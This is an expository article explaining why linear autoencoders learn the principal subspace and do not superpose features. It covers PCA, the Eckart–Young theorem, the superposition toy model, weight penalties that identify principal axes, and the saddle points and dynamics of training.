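# Why linear autoencoders learn principal subspaces and do not superpose features

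## Autoencoders, features and principal components

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. The encoder turns the input into a list of numbers called the hidden layer, and the decoder rebuilds the input from that list. If the hidden layer were as wide as the input, the network could copy everything straight through, so designers usually give it fewer dimensions than the input, making it a bottleneck. Training adjusts the weights to bring the rebuilt input as close as possible to the original. Closeness is most often measured by squared error, which is the squared difference at each output, summed over the outputs and averaged over the data.

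The encoder and decoder of a linear autoencoder are matrices, with a constant added at the end. Such a network does much the same job as principal component analysis, a statistical method that *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) traces to Pearson in 1901 and Hotelling in 1933. The linear case drew new attention when Elhage, Hume and colleagues used it as a baseline in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They were studying how a network can hold more separate pieces of information than it has dimensions, which the linear network did not do.

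The input x is a column of n numbers x_1, …, x_n, each of which is a feature. The bottleneck has m dimensions, with m smaller than n.

### Linear maps and rank

A matrix A acts on x by adding up its own columns, each scaled by one entry of x:

Ax = x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 + … + x_n a_n,

where a_j is column j. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, draws the useful consequence: whoever knows where a matrix sends the unit vector along each axis knows where it sends everything.

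A 2 × 2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse whose shape and orientation depend on the matrix. *Singular Value Decomposition* (Agron, 2026) builds the whole theory from this observation and mentions the degenerate case in which the ellipse collapses to a segment. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) is an example. It sends (x_1, x_2) to (x_1 − x_2, x_2 − x_1). The two outputs are always negatives of each other, so the entire plane lands on a single diagonal line and the circle lands on a segment of it.

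The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions that its outputs fill, which is two for the ellipse and one for the segment. In three dimensions, a matrix of rank 3 turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, one of rank 2 flattens it into a filled ellipse, and one of rank 1 reduces it to a segment.

The encoder maps the input x to the m numbers in the bottleneck, and the decoder maps those to n outputs, so together they act as one n × n matrix M of rank at most m. The network's output is Mx + b, where the constant b, called the bias, shifts the set of possible outputs without adding a dimension. With three features and a bottleneck of two, every reconstruction therefore lies on one plane, and training determines which plane it is and where each input lands on it.

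Many of the models below use tied weights, meaning the decoder is the transpose of the encoder (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). If the encoder is W, then M = W^T W. The degenerate matrix above has this form, with W = [1, −1].

### Variance and principal components

The best plane depends on how the data spread out. The variance v_i of feature i is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when neither tendency is stronger. Features with zero covariance are called uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition than being independent. For example, if x is distributed symmetrically about zero, then x and x² have zero covariance even though x determines x².

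The covariance matrix Σ is an n × n table with the variances on the diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. Large off-diagonal entries are a sign of redundancy. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, gives the example of three badly placed cameras filming a ball that bounces on a spring. Each camera records two coordinates, so there are six numbers per frame, but the ball only moves back and forth along a line. The six numbers therefore vary together, and a single well-chosen number could replace them.

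Now suppose two features each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1. Plotted as points, the data form an elliptical cloud that leans along the diagonal. The variance along a unit vector u is u^T Σ u, where Σ is the covariance matrix. This is 2 along either feature's axis, 3 along (1, 1)/√2, and 1 along (1, −1)/√2. These two diagonals are the long and short axes of the cloud. They are also eigenvectors of Σ, the directions that Σ scales without turning. Σ maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, −1) to itself.

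These eigenvectors, ordered from most to least variance along them, are the principal components. The first accounts for 3 of the 4 units of variance. The total is the same for any choice of perpendicular axes (2 + 2 = 3 + 1), but the principal components concentrate as much of it as possible in the first few directions.

The procedure in Shlens works in any number of dimensions. It first finds the direction of largest variance, then repeatedly finds the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain. For a cloud of data points shaped like a flattened loaf of bread, the first component runs along the length, the second across the width and the third through the thickness. The first m components together span the principal subspace. For the loaf with m = 2, this is the plane of length and width, which stays the same whichever pair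 of axes is used to describe it.

When the features are uncorrelated, Σ has zeros off the diagonal, the cloud lines up with the feature axes, and the principal components are those axes in order of variance. If some of the variances are also equal, the cloud is round in those directions, and any set of perpendicular axes spanning them works equally well as principal components. This matters for the toy model below, whose features usually all have the same variance.

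### Orthogonal projection

An orthogonal projector P is a matrix that sends each point to the nearest point of a given subspace. When the sun is straight overhead, a fly's shadow on level ground is an orthogonal projection, which keeps the two horizontal coordinates and drops the height. Late in the afternoon, the shadow falls off to one side and is no longer the point on the ground nearest the fly. Both projections leave points on the ground where they are, so applying either matrix twice is the same as applying it once (P² = P). Only the matrix for the overhead sun is also symmetric (P^T = P).

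Orthogonal projection onto the line y = x sends (3, 1) to (2, 2) and leaves a residual of (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the line. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add, 10 = 8 + 2, so the more of a point's length an orthogonal projection retains, the smaller its squared error.

If the columns of a matrix U are m perpendicular vectors of length 1, the projector onto the space they span is P = U U^T. Chen interprets this product as a code, in which U^T turns x into m coordinates and U turns those coordinates back into a point in the original n-dimensional space. Principal component analysis uses the first m principal components as the columns of U and applies the code to data with the mean subtracted. It is therefore a linear autoencoder with tied weights, where W = U^T. The converse is less obvious, because the definition of a linear autoencoder doesn't require its weight vectors to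 be perpendicular or of length 1, or M to be a projector. If training produces a projector, the squared error must be the reason.

### Features as directions

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear in an image, or a mention of a particular person in a text. Elhage and colleagues consider several definitions and tentatively favor defining a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to. For a linear autoencoder, a narrower definition is enough, where a feature is one input quantity x_i that the network has to represent.

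The encoder W has one column per feature. By the column rule, the hidden layer h is

h = Wx = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n.

Column w_i is the feature direction of feature i. When the feature is active (nonzero), it moves h along w_i in proportion to its value. The features may be complicated functions of pixels or words; only the step from feature values to h has to be linear.

To get feature i back, the tied decoder takes the dot product of h with w_i, which measures how much of h lies along that direction:

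w_i · h = |w_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j) x_j.

The first term is the signal. The second is interference (sometimes called cross-talk), the part of the readout that other active features cause. It vanishes if w_i is perpendicular to all the other directions, but at most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions. If three directions of length 1 lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, each pair has a dot product of −½. An input with the first feature at 1 and the others absent then gives the readouts 1, −½ and −½.

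The dot product with w_i is one case of a linear readout, which is any estimate of a feature formed as a fixed weighted sum of the hidden activations, with or without a constant. The usual score for a readout x̂_i, linear or otherwise, is

R² = 1 − (average of (x_i − x̂_i)²) / v_i.

A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's mean scores 0.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, on overlapping directions, so that each feature can still be recovered, though published definitions differ on how well. Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) start with two features that each have their own neuron and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and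 rotating them back separates the features without loss. Superposition depends on the overlap between feature directions, which a rotation does not change.

The smallest case of real overlap has two features and one hidden dimension. With W = [1, −1], the hidden value is h = x_1 − x_2, so the features push it in opposite directions. The tied decoder returns (h, −h). A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then becomes useful. It replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

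| Input (x_1, x_2) | Hidden value h | Linear readout (h, −h) | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When one feature is 1 and the other is 0, the linear readout is correct for the active feature but gives −1 for the absent one. This −1 is pure interference, and the ReLU sets it to 0. When both features are 1, their contributions to the hidden value cancel, leaving the same value as an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. The average error this causes depends on how often both features are active. If they are independent and each is active in one input in twenty, both are active in only one in four hundred.

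### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues built their toy model to see whether a trained network would learn an arrangement like this one on its own. Their synthetic data imitate three properties they believe features have in real networks: most features are absent most of the time, features far outnumber neurons, and some features matter more than others. The input x represents the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, so the features are already separated and the model only has to pass them through the bottleneck.

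Each feature is zero with probability 1 − p, which the original paper calls the sparsity S. Otherwise its value is uniform between 0 and 1. The activation probability p is usually the same for all features, and a small p makes them sparse. In the basic version the features are independent, hence uncorrelated. Each has mean p/2 and mean square p/3, so its variance is p/3 − p²/4. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary and think an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural.

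The model comes in two variants, which share the encoder h = Wx and differ in the last step:

linear: x' = W^T h + b

ReLU output: x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

The ReLU acts on each output separately. Because the decoder is tied to the encoder, the network writes and reads feature i along the same vector w_i, which makes w_i unambiguously the feature's direction in the hidden layer. The bias b lets the model output a feature's average value when it does not represent that feature. In the ReLU variant, a negative bias also pushes small positive interference below zero, where the ReLU removes it. The paper justifies the activation function at the output on the grounds that a real network applies one whenever it computes further with its features.

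The loss is squared error with a weight on each feature, summed over the inputs:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)².

The weight I_i is the importance of feature i. In one of the main experiments, n is 20, m is 5 and I_i is 0.7^i, so an error on the first feature adds roughly 900 times as much to the loss as the same error on the last. A larger run has 80 features, 20 hidden dimensions and importances that decrease more slowly, as 0.9^i.

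When the features are sparse enough, a model with m hidden dimensions and a ReLU at the output learns to represent more than m features. If the ReLU is removed, the model trained on the same data with the same loss represents only m.

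## Why a linear bottleneck keeps the directions of greatest variance

The linear toy model represents only m features because of a limit that applies to every linear autoencoder. The bottleneck keeps the rank of M at m or below, and within that limit training has to find the M and b that minimize

E |x − Mx − b|²,

where E denotes the average over the data and every feature has importance 1. The best M is the orthogonal projector onto the principal subspace, and the smallest possible error is the variance that lies outside that subspace.

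The usual way to minimize a squared error is to vary each entry of the matrix separately and set the derivatives to zero. That doesn't work here because the entries of a low-rank matrix are not independent, as Eckart and Young (1936) noted in *The Approximation of One Matrix by Another of Lower Rank*. The problem is also not convex, even though the error is quadratic and the network linear, as Baldi and Lu (2011) warn in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders*. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted solutions is also permitted. But a network with two features and one hidden dimension can keep feature 1 alone or feature 2 alone, and the average of those two matrices outputs half of each feature, so it has rank 2, which one hidden dimension does not permit. A geometric argument avoids both difficulties.

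### The bias takes care of the means

Suppose M is fixed and only b can change. The error vector x − Mx − b has a mean and some spread around it. Its average squared length is the total variance of its entries plus the squared length of its mean. Changing b moves the mean and leaves the variance alone, so the best b makes the mean zero. If μ is the vector of feature means, this gives b = μ − Mμ, and the output becomes

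μ + M(x − μ).

With the best bias, the matrix acts only on deviations from the mean, and the bias adds the means back at the end, so the network works on centred data. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues derive the same formula in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) for a network with a second bias in the hidden layer. The decoder turns that second bias into another constant at the output, so it doesn't change what the network can compute.

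Without a bias, the average products E[x_i x_j], which include the means, replace the covariances. In the toy model with equal activation probabilities, each of these products is larger than the corresponding covariance by p²/4. The direction (1, 1, …, 1) then has the eigenvalue v + np²/4, where v is the variance of a single feature, while every direction perpendicular to it has the eigenvalue v. With 20 features and p = 0.1, these eigenvalues are 0.081 and 0.031. A network without a bias would therefore use one of its hidden dimensions for the overall level of activity, which a bias can supply without using a hidden dimension.

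### From squared error to a matrix problem

Let y = x − μ be the centred input. The error vector is now (I − M)y, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Its squared length is a weighted sum of products y_j y_k, with weights that depend only on M. Averaging over the data turns each product into the covariance Σ_jk, so

E |y − My|² = tr[(I − M) Σ (I − M)^T] = ‖Σ^(1/2) − MΣ^(1/2)‖².

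Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, whose square is the sum of the squared entries. Σ^(1/2) is the symmetric square root of Σ, which gives Σ when multiplied by itself. The principal components q_1, …, q_n are vectors of length 1, and the variances along them, λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … ≥ λ_n, are the eigenvalues of Σ. The matrix Σ^(1/2) multiplies each q_i by √λ_i.

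MΣ^(1/2) has rank at most m, because multiplying M by another matrix cannot raise its rank. Training a linear autoencoder therefore amounts to approximating the fixed matrix Σ^(1/2) by a matrix of rank at most m.

Measured along the principal components, the same error is

λ_1 |q_1 − Mq_1|² + … + λ_n |q_n − Mq_n|².

However many inputs the original data contain, this loss is the same function of M as the error on a data set of just n points, with one at distance √λ_i along the i-th principal component. Kunin and colleagues use the same reduction but place points at both ends of each axis, which doubles the loss.

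### Why the Eckart–Young theorem holds

The singular values of a matrix are the half-lengths of the axes of the ellipsoid to which it maps the unit sphere. The Eckart–Young theorem gives the smallest squared Frobenius norm of the difference between a matrix and an approximation of rank m or less. This minimum is the sum of the squares of all but the m largest singular values, and an approximation that keeps the m longest axes and flattens the others achieves it.

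Image compression is a common illustration. *The singular value decomposition* (Higham, 2015) shows a 1067 by 1600 pixel photograph of a blackboard and its rank-40 approximation. The approximation consists of 40 columns, 40 rows and 40 singular values, which is 106,720 numbers instead of about 1.7 million.

The singular values of Σ^(1/2) are the √λ_i, so the theorem puts the minimum error of a linear autoencoder at

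λ_(m+1) + λ_(m+2) + … + λ_n.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the best M is a projector, and the second finds the subspace it projects onto.

For the first part, take any M of rank at most m. Its outputs lie in a subspace S with at most m dimensions. Let P be the orthogonal projector onto S. Py is the point of S nearest to y, so My cannot be nearer. Replacing M by P therefore never increases the squared error on any input, and P also has rank at most m, so we need only consider orthogonal projectors when minimizing the error. Tying the weights does not raise the minimum error, since a tied network can compute any such P.

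For the second part, recall from Pythagoras that |y|² = |Py|² + |y − Py|². The total variance is fixed, so minimizing the error means maximizing the variance that P retains. Measured along the principal components, the retained variance is

λ_1 c_1 + λ_2 c_2 + … + λ_n c_n, with c_i = |Pq_i|².

The number c_i is the share of principal component i that lies inside S. It is 1 if the component lies wholly in S and 0 if it is perpendicular to S. These shares add up to the trace of P, which is the dimension of S and so at most m. Since no share can exceed 1 and the total cannot exceed m, S keeps the most variance when the m components with the largest variances each have a share of 1.

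Suppose the data has three principal components with variances 5, 3 and 1, and the bottleneck has two dimensions. The plane spanned by the first two components retains 8 of the 9 units of variance. A plane that contains the first component but tilts halfway between the other two retains all of the first component's variance and half of each of the others', or 5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 7 units. The tilt therefore doubles the error from 1 to 2.

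The budget argument is exact. The amount by which any other allocation falls short of λ_1 + … + λ_m is

λ_1(1 − c_1) + … + λ_m(1 − c_m) − λ_(m+1) c_(m+1) − … − λ_n c_n.

Every λ in the positive terms is at least λ_m, and every λ in the negative terms is at most λ_m. Replacing them all by λ_m therefore cannot increase the expression, which becomes λ_m(m − c_1 − … − c_n). This is never negative, because the shares add up to at most m. The same proof covers the general theorem if we treat the columns of the given matrix as the data points.

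Eckart and Young instead considered tiny rotations of the approximating matrix. When the error is at its minimum, no such rotation can reduce it, and they showed that this forces the approximating matrix to share the original matrix's axes. The error is then the sum of squared differences between the two matrices' singular values. The approximating matrix can have at most m nonzero singular values, so the error is smallest when these match the m largest of the original's.

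Because the discarded variances are the smallest ones, a linear autoencoder need not lose more than a fraction (n − m)/n of the total variance. It loses exactly that fraction when the variances along all the principal components are equal. For example, if twenty uncorrelated features have equal variance and the bottleneck has five dimensions, no linear network can recover more than a quarter of the total variance.

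### When the optimum is unique

The best subspace is unique if λ_m is strictly larger than λ_(m+1), because only one allocation of the budget then attains the maximum. Ties between other variances do not affect uniqueness. For example, if the variances are 3, 3 and 1, a two-dimensional bottleneck has one best plane, but a one-dimensional bottleneck can use any line in that plane equally well.

For M to be unique, the data must also vary in every direction. In the recordings of the ball on a spring, six camera coordinates described motion along a single line. A one-dimensional bottleneck has to reproduce that line, but the error does not constrain what M does to inputs off that line, because they never occur.

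Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, considered distinct eigenvalues a mild assumption because a little noise in the data is enough to separate them. In the toy model, however, the eigenvalues are equal by design. Its features are uncorrelated and equally likely to be active, so every direction has variance v and every m-dimensional subspace gives the same error, (n − m)v. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, unequal feature importances break this tie.

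### Two correlated features and one hidden number

Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the bottleneck has one dimension. The simplest code stores feature 1 and outputs 0 for feature 2. It reproduces feature 1 perfectly, so the total expected squared error is 1, the variance of feature 2.

The decoder can lower the loss using the same hidden number. Since the features tend to be high together, the best linear guess for feature 2 is 0.8 x_1. The variance of x_2 − 0.8 x_1 is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the loss falls to 0.36.

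A third code stores the normalized sum h = (x_1 + x_2)/√2. The decoder multiplies h by 1/√2 for each output, so both outputs are the average (x_1 + x_2)/2. Feature 1 is off by (x_1 − x_2)/2, and feature 2 is off by the same amount in the opposite direction. The variance of x_1 − x_2 is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so each feature has a mean squared error of 0.1, and the total is 0.2.

| Hidden number | Reconstruction | Error on feature 1 | Error on feature 2 | Total |
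|---|---|---|---|---|
| x_1 | (x_1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x_1 | (x_1, 0.8 x_1) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| (x_1 + x_2)/√2 | both outputs (x_1 + x_2)/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

No linear code can have an error below 0.2. The principal components are the two diagonals, as in the earlier example with variances of 2, and the variances along them are 1.8 and 0.2. The third code keeps the first diagonal, so it loses only the variance of 0.2 along the second. It doesn't reproduce feature 1 perfectly, but its R² is 0.9 on both features, which is better in total than 1 and 0.64.

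The improvement from 0.36 to 0.2 also follows the two parts of the proof. The second code moves each input straight up or down to the line through (1, 0.8), rather than to the nearest point on the line. Projecting orthogonally onto the same line lowers the error to about 0.22, and rotating the line to the diagonal lowers it to 0.2.

### Only means and covariances matter

For a given M and b, the average error depends only on the means and covariances of the data. Two data sets with the same means and covariances therefore give the same average error for every choice of weights, and so have the same optimum, even if one is sparse and the other dense.

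We can turn the correlated pair into such a sparse data set. We assume the original pair follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so both features are almost always nonzero. We then multiply each pair by 10 with probability 1/100 and by 0 otherwise, so both features are absent 99 times out of 100. The average squared multiplier is 100/100 = 1, so the variances and the covariance don't change, and the three codes still have average squared errors of 1, 0.36 and 0.2. But the error is spread differently over the inputs. The third code reconstructs the empty inputs perfectly and has an average squared error of 20 on the rest, which still averages to 0.2 over all inputs.

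The same is true of the toy model's independent features. At p = 0.05, each has a mean of 0.025 and a variance of about 0.016. Independent Gaussian features with that mean and variance are never exactly zero, yet every linear autoencoder has the same average error on both kinds of data. When all the features share one activation probability, changing p multiplies their variances by the same factor, which changes the minimum error but not the set of best subspaces.

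A network with a ReLU at the output has no such property. In the earlier network with two features, one hidden dimension and W = [1, −1], if neither feature is negative and x_1 is the larger, the outputs are x_1 − x_2 and 0, so each is too small by x_2. In general, even when some values are negative, each output is off by the smaller of the two feature values, and the total squared error is twice the square of that value.

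Two data sets each have two independent features with mean 0.05 and variance 0.0475. In the sparse data set, each feature is 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. In the dense one, both features are Gaussian. For both data sets, the best linear autoencoder keeps one feature and replaces the other with its mean.

| Average squared error | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear autoencoder | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
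| ReLU network with W = [1, −1] and no bias | 0.005 | 0.075 |

On the sparse data, the ReLU network makes errors only when both features are active, which happens once in 400 inputs. Its error is about a tenth of the linear network's. On the dense data, the same weights do worse than the linear network. The two columns have the same means and covariances, so the whole advantage on sparse data comes from properties of the distribution that cannot affect a linear network's average error.

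The error can vary a great deal from one input to another. Baldi and Hornik note that a trained linear autoencoder distorts a new input by exactly the input's distance from the principal subspace. A rare input far from the subspace is reconstructed poorly, and it affects the weights only through its contribution to the means and covariances.

### Extra linear layers

Adding more linear layers to the encoder or decoder does not help. If the network has matrices A_1, A_2, …, A_k with no activation functions between them, M is their product. Multiplying by a matrix cannot increase the number of dimensions the data span, so the rank of M is at most the width of the narrowest layer. The layers' biases combine into one constant at the output, as the hidden bias did above.

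The extra layers do not rule out any solution either. Every M of rank at most m factors into an encoder that computes m numbers and a decoder that uses them. If no hidden layer is narrower than m, each wider layer can pass those numbers on unchanged through m of its units and leave the rest at zero. A network with layer widths 20, 12, 5, 12 and 20 can therefore compute the same maps as one with widths 20, 5 and 20, and both have the same minimum error, though depth can still affect the course of training. Baldi proved this equivalence in *Linear Learning* and pointed out that the best map can be split among the layers in many ways. Narrowing one of the 12-unit layers to 3 units would reduce m to 3.

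### History of the result

The theorem came from the statistics of mental testing. Eckart and Young worked with tables of people's scores on a set of tests. Factor theorists assumed that a matrix of lower rank could approximate such a table well, which would mean that a few underlying abilities account for most of the scores. Eckart and Young found the best approximation of any given rank, but warned that the numerical work might be prohibitive. They also showed that this matrix gives the best approximation to the table of correlations between the tests.

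Half a century later, neural network researchers were training autoencoders by backpropagation, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. Bourlard and Kamp (1988), in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*, showed that the optimal weights can be computed directly from the singular value decomposition, without this training. Their result also covers some networks with nonlinear hidden units.

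Baldi and Hornik extended the analysis from the minimum to the whole error surface. They proved that, when the eigenvalues are distinct, the projector onto the principal subspace is the only local minimum and every other point where the gradient vanishes is a saddle point. Their theorem also covers linear networks whose target differs from their input. The best map for these networks computes the ordinary least-squares prediction of the target, with no rank limit, and then projects it onto the m directions in which the predictions vary most.

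## The subspace is determined, the axes within it are not

The Eckart–Young argument proves that the best linear autoencoder keeps the principal subspace. It doesn't prove that each hidden unit computes one principal component, and generally the units don't. It also doesn't prove that training reaches the best network, which depends on the error surface and on whether the weights are tied. People often say that a linear autoencoder learns the principal components, which can mean any of these three things.

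### The freedom to mix hidden units

The loss depends on the encoder W and the decoder D only through their product M = DW. Take any invertible m × m matrix G, apply it after the encoder, and undo it before the decoder:

(DG⁻¹)(GW) = DW.

The hidden values change from h to Gh, but every output stays the same, and so does the loss.

Suppose again that the variances along the principal components are 5, 3 and 1 and the bottleneck has two dimensions. One optimal network has hidden values h_1 and h_2 equal to the first two principal components, which are uncorrelated and have variances 5 and 3. Another computes (h_1 + h_2)/√2 and (h_1 − h_2)/√2, which each have variance 4 and have a correlation of ¼. A third computes h_1 and h_1 + h_2, whose correlation is 0.79, and its decoder subtracts the first from the second to recover h_2. All three networks have an error of 1.

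*From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) lists three ways the hidden values can differ from true principal components. They can be correlated, they have no particular order, and they are not nested, meaning that the first few units of a trained network need not form the best smaller code. In the example, deleting the second unit of the first network raises the error from 1 to 4, while deleting either unit of the second network raises it to 5.

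Baldi and Hornik expected training to produce a rather random-looking G. They thought this explained why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with principal component analysis, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. So even in a perfectly trained network, a single hidden unit need not mean anything by itself.

Tied weights leave less freedom. If the encoder becomes GW, the decoder becomes W^T G^T, so the output stays the same only if G^T G = I. This restricts G to rotations and reflections, which allow the second network above but not the third. With five hidden units, the restriction reduces the number of free parameters in G from 25 to 10.

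The difference affects how feature directions can be interpreted. In a tied network, the dot product w_i · w_j is an entry of M, so no permitted change of axes can alter it. With a separate decoder, G can make perpendicular encoder columns overlap without changing the output, so overlap between encoder columns alone is not evidence of how the network treats the features.

With one hidden unit, the subspace has only one axis, so the unit computes the first principal component, up to scale and sign. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) proves this case separately.

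### How weight penalties pick out axes

Many training setups add a penalty on the squared weights, known as L2 regularization. The loss becomes

E |y − DWy|² + γ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²),

where y is the centered input and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Now stretching has a cost. If the encoder and decoder weights of a unit have equal length, multiplying the first by g and dividing the second by g changes the unit's penalty in proportion to g² + 1/g², which is smallest at g = 1. A rotation leaves the sum of squares alone, so it remains free.

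Kunin and colleagues proved that the decoder is the transpose of the encoder wherever the gradient of this loss is zero, so a network with separate weights ends up with tied weights. In their experiment with 20-dimensional synthetic data and 10 hidden units, the encoder and the transposed decoder converged to each other under this penalty, but not without a penalty or with a penalty on only the product DW.

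The penalty also shrinks the output. Along a principal component with variance λ, encoder and decoder weights that both equal a contribute

λ(1 − a²)² + 2γa²

to the loss. The minimum is at a² = 1 − γ/λ, or at zero if λ is below γ. With γ = 1, the network multiplies the component of variance 5 by 0.8 and the component of variance 3 by 0.67. M is no longer a projector, and the unequal factors identify the axes. A singular value decomposition of the decoder returns the principal components in order, although any individual hidden unit may still be a mixture of them.

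This result began with Plaut's claim that the singular vectors of the decoder are the principal components even without a penalty. His experiments agreed with this, but Kunin and colleagues found from the code that he had trained with L2 regularization. His paper now carries a notice of an error in the proof of its main theorem. The proof treats the eigenvectors of the projector as unique, but a projector leaves every vector in its subspace unchanged, so any perpendicular axes in that subspace are eigenvectors.

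*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) removes the remaining rotations by giving each hidden unit its own penalty, γ_1 < γ_2 < … < γ_m. If the largest penalty is smaller than every retained variance, the global minimum puts the first principal component on the first unit, the second on the second, and so on, with only the signs undetermined. The paper also proves that every local minimum is global.

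The ordering follows from the one-component loss, whose minimum value is 2γ − γ²/λ. A heavy penalty therefore adds least to the loss when it falls on a component with small variance. With penalties of 0.1 and 0.2, the right order gives a total loss of about 1.585 in the example, including the discarded component, compared with 1.589 for the reverse order. Larger penalties would widen this gap, but they would also shrink the outputs more.

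Because the gap is small, training is slow. Bao and colleagues describe the error surface as a narrow, nearly circular valley. Gradient descent quickly drops into the valley, which amounts to finding the principal subspace, and then creeps along the almost level floor toward the right rotation. The steep walls limit how large a step it can take without overshooting. The usual measure of this difficulty is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature at the minimum to the smallest. Bao and colleagues proved that it is at least

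2(m − 1)(λ_1 − λ_m)[(λ_2 − λ_m) + … + (λ_(m−1) − λ_m)] / (λ_1 λ_m).

If the retained variances are m, m − 1, …, 1, this bound is about 38 for five hidden units and about 6,200 for twenty. Even these figures assume the best possible penalties, which can't be chosen without knowing the variances in advance.

Another way to order the units is nested dropout, which randomly switches off all units after some position, so the first few must encode the input on their own. Bao and colleagues analyzed a version that averages over the possible positions, and its condition number grows at least as fast as m². On synthetic data with 1,000 dimensions, once the hidden layer was large, neither this method nor unequal penalties aligned the units even loosely with the principal components within 50,000 passes through the data, and this failure was barely visible in the reconstruction error.

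The slowness comes from using the loss to choose the axes. Once training has found the subspace, a singular value decomposition in the small hidden space can find the principal components directly. Bao and colleagues also added a small rotation to each gradient step to remove correlations between hidden units. The decoder receives the opposite rotation, so the reconstruction is not disturbed. With this change, the hidden units aligned with the principal components much faster.

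### The other critical points are saddles

Gradient descent can stop only at a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Baldi and Hornik showed that in a linear autoencoder with separate weights and no penalty, each critical point corresponds to a subset of at most m principal components. At that point, M projects the data onto the space spanned by the subset, and the error is the sum of the variances of the components left out.

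For variances 5, 3 and 1 and two hidden units, there are seven such subsets. Kunin and colleagues give a formula for the number of independent directions in which the error curves downward at each one.

| Principal components kept | Error | Directions of descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 |
| Third | 8 | 4 |
| Second | 6 | 3 |
| Second and third | 5 | 2 |
| First | 4 | 2 |
| First and third | 3 | 1 |
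| First and second | 1 | 0 |

In the network that keeps the first and third components, rotating the third direction by an angle θ toward the missing second one changes the error to 3 − 2 sin²θ. The error has zero slope at θ = 0 but falls on both sides, so this network is at a saddle point. The same kind of rotation lowers the error whenever a network omits a component while keeping a weaker one. A network with an unused hidden dimension can instead lower its error by gradually adding another component.

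The number of saddles grows quickly with the size of the network. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (Frye, Wadia and colleagues, 2019) counts 2,516 saddles and one minimum for a network with 16 inputs and 4 hidden units, treating networks that differ only by an invertible matrix G as the same.

In principle, training can stop at a saddle. For instance, if all the weights start at zero, they never change. Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice, because training usually computes each update from one or a few examples, so the updates differ from the true gradient.

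### Strong directions come first

Saddles can still slow training down. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found formulas for the weights, at every moment of training, of a linear network that learns to map inputs to given targets. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights that keep the directions separate. Under these assumptions, the network learns each direction along an S-shaped curve, in a time inversely proportional to the strength of the relation between input and target along that direction.

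In an autoencoder whose inputs all have equal variance, every direction has the same strength, so unequal variances need a separate calculation. Let a be the encoder weight along a principal component with variance λ, and b the matching decoder weight. The network multiplies that component by u = ab, and its loss is λ(1 − u)². With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate 2λb(1 − u) and b at the rate 2λa(1 − u). If the two weights start equal, they remain equal, and u grows at the rate

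4λu(1 − u).

u grows slowly at first because it is small, then rapidly, then slowly again as it approaches 1. From a small starting value u_0, it reaches ½ after time ln(1/u_0 − 1)/(4λ), so a component with twice the variance takes half as long from the same u_0.

Starting from u_0 = 0.001, the component of variance 5 reaches ½ at time 0.35 and the component of variance 3 at 0.58. The error starts near 9, then falls toward 4 and later toward 1. These are the errors at the critical points in the table where the network keeps no components, the first component, and the first two. Smaller starting weights delay both rises without changing their steepness, so the error has clearer plateaus. The third component would reach ½ at 1.73 on its own, but the first two have filled the hidden layer by then.

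Assuming that the starting weights keep the directions separate is a simplification, since random weights mix them. In the general equations of Saxe and colleagues, the encoder and decoder weights for one direction reinforce each other, while weights for different directions push one another apart in the hidden layer until they are perpendicular. In simulations from small random weights, this competition slowed learning somewhat, but the formulas were still a reasonable approximation. Networks with a nonlinear activation function behaved similarly on the same task, though Saxe and colleagues caution that this probably depends on the problem.

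Golikov, Gusev and Yarotsky (2026), in *A Prism Hierarchy of Learning Regimes in Large Linear Autoencoders*, proved that tied weights produce the same kind of curve when they are initialized randomly and the hidden layer is much wider than the input. The rate for each direction is again proportional to its variance. A bottleneck behaves differently because the directions compete for a limited number of hidden dimensions.

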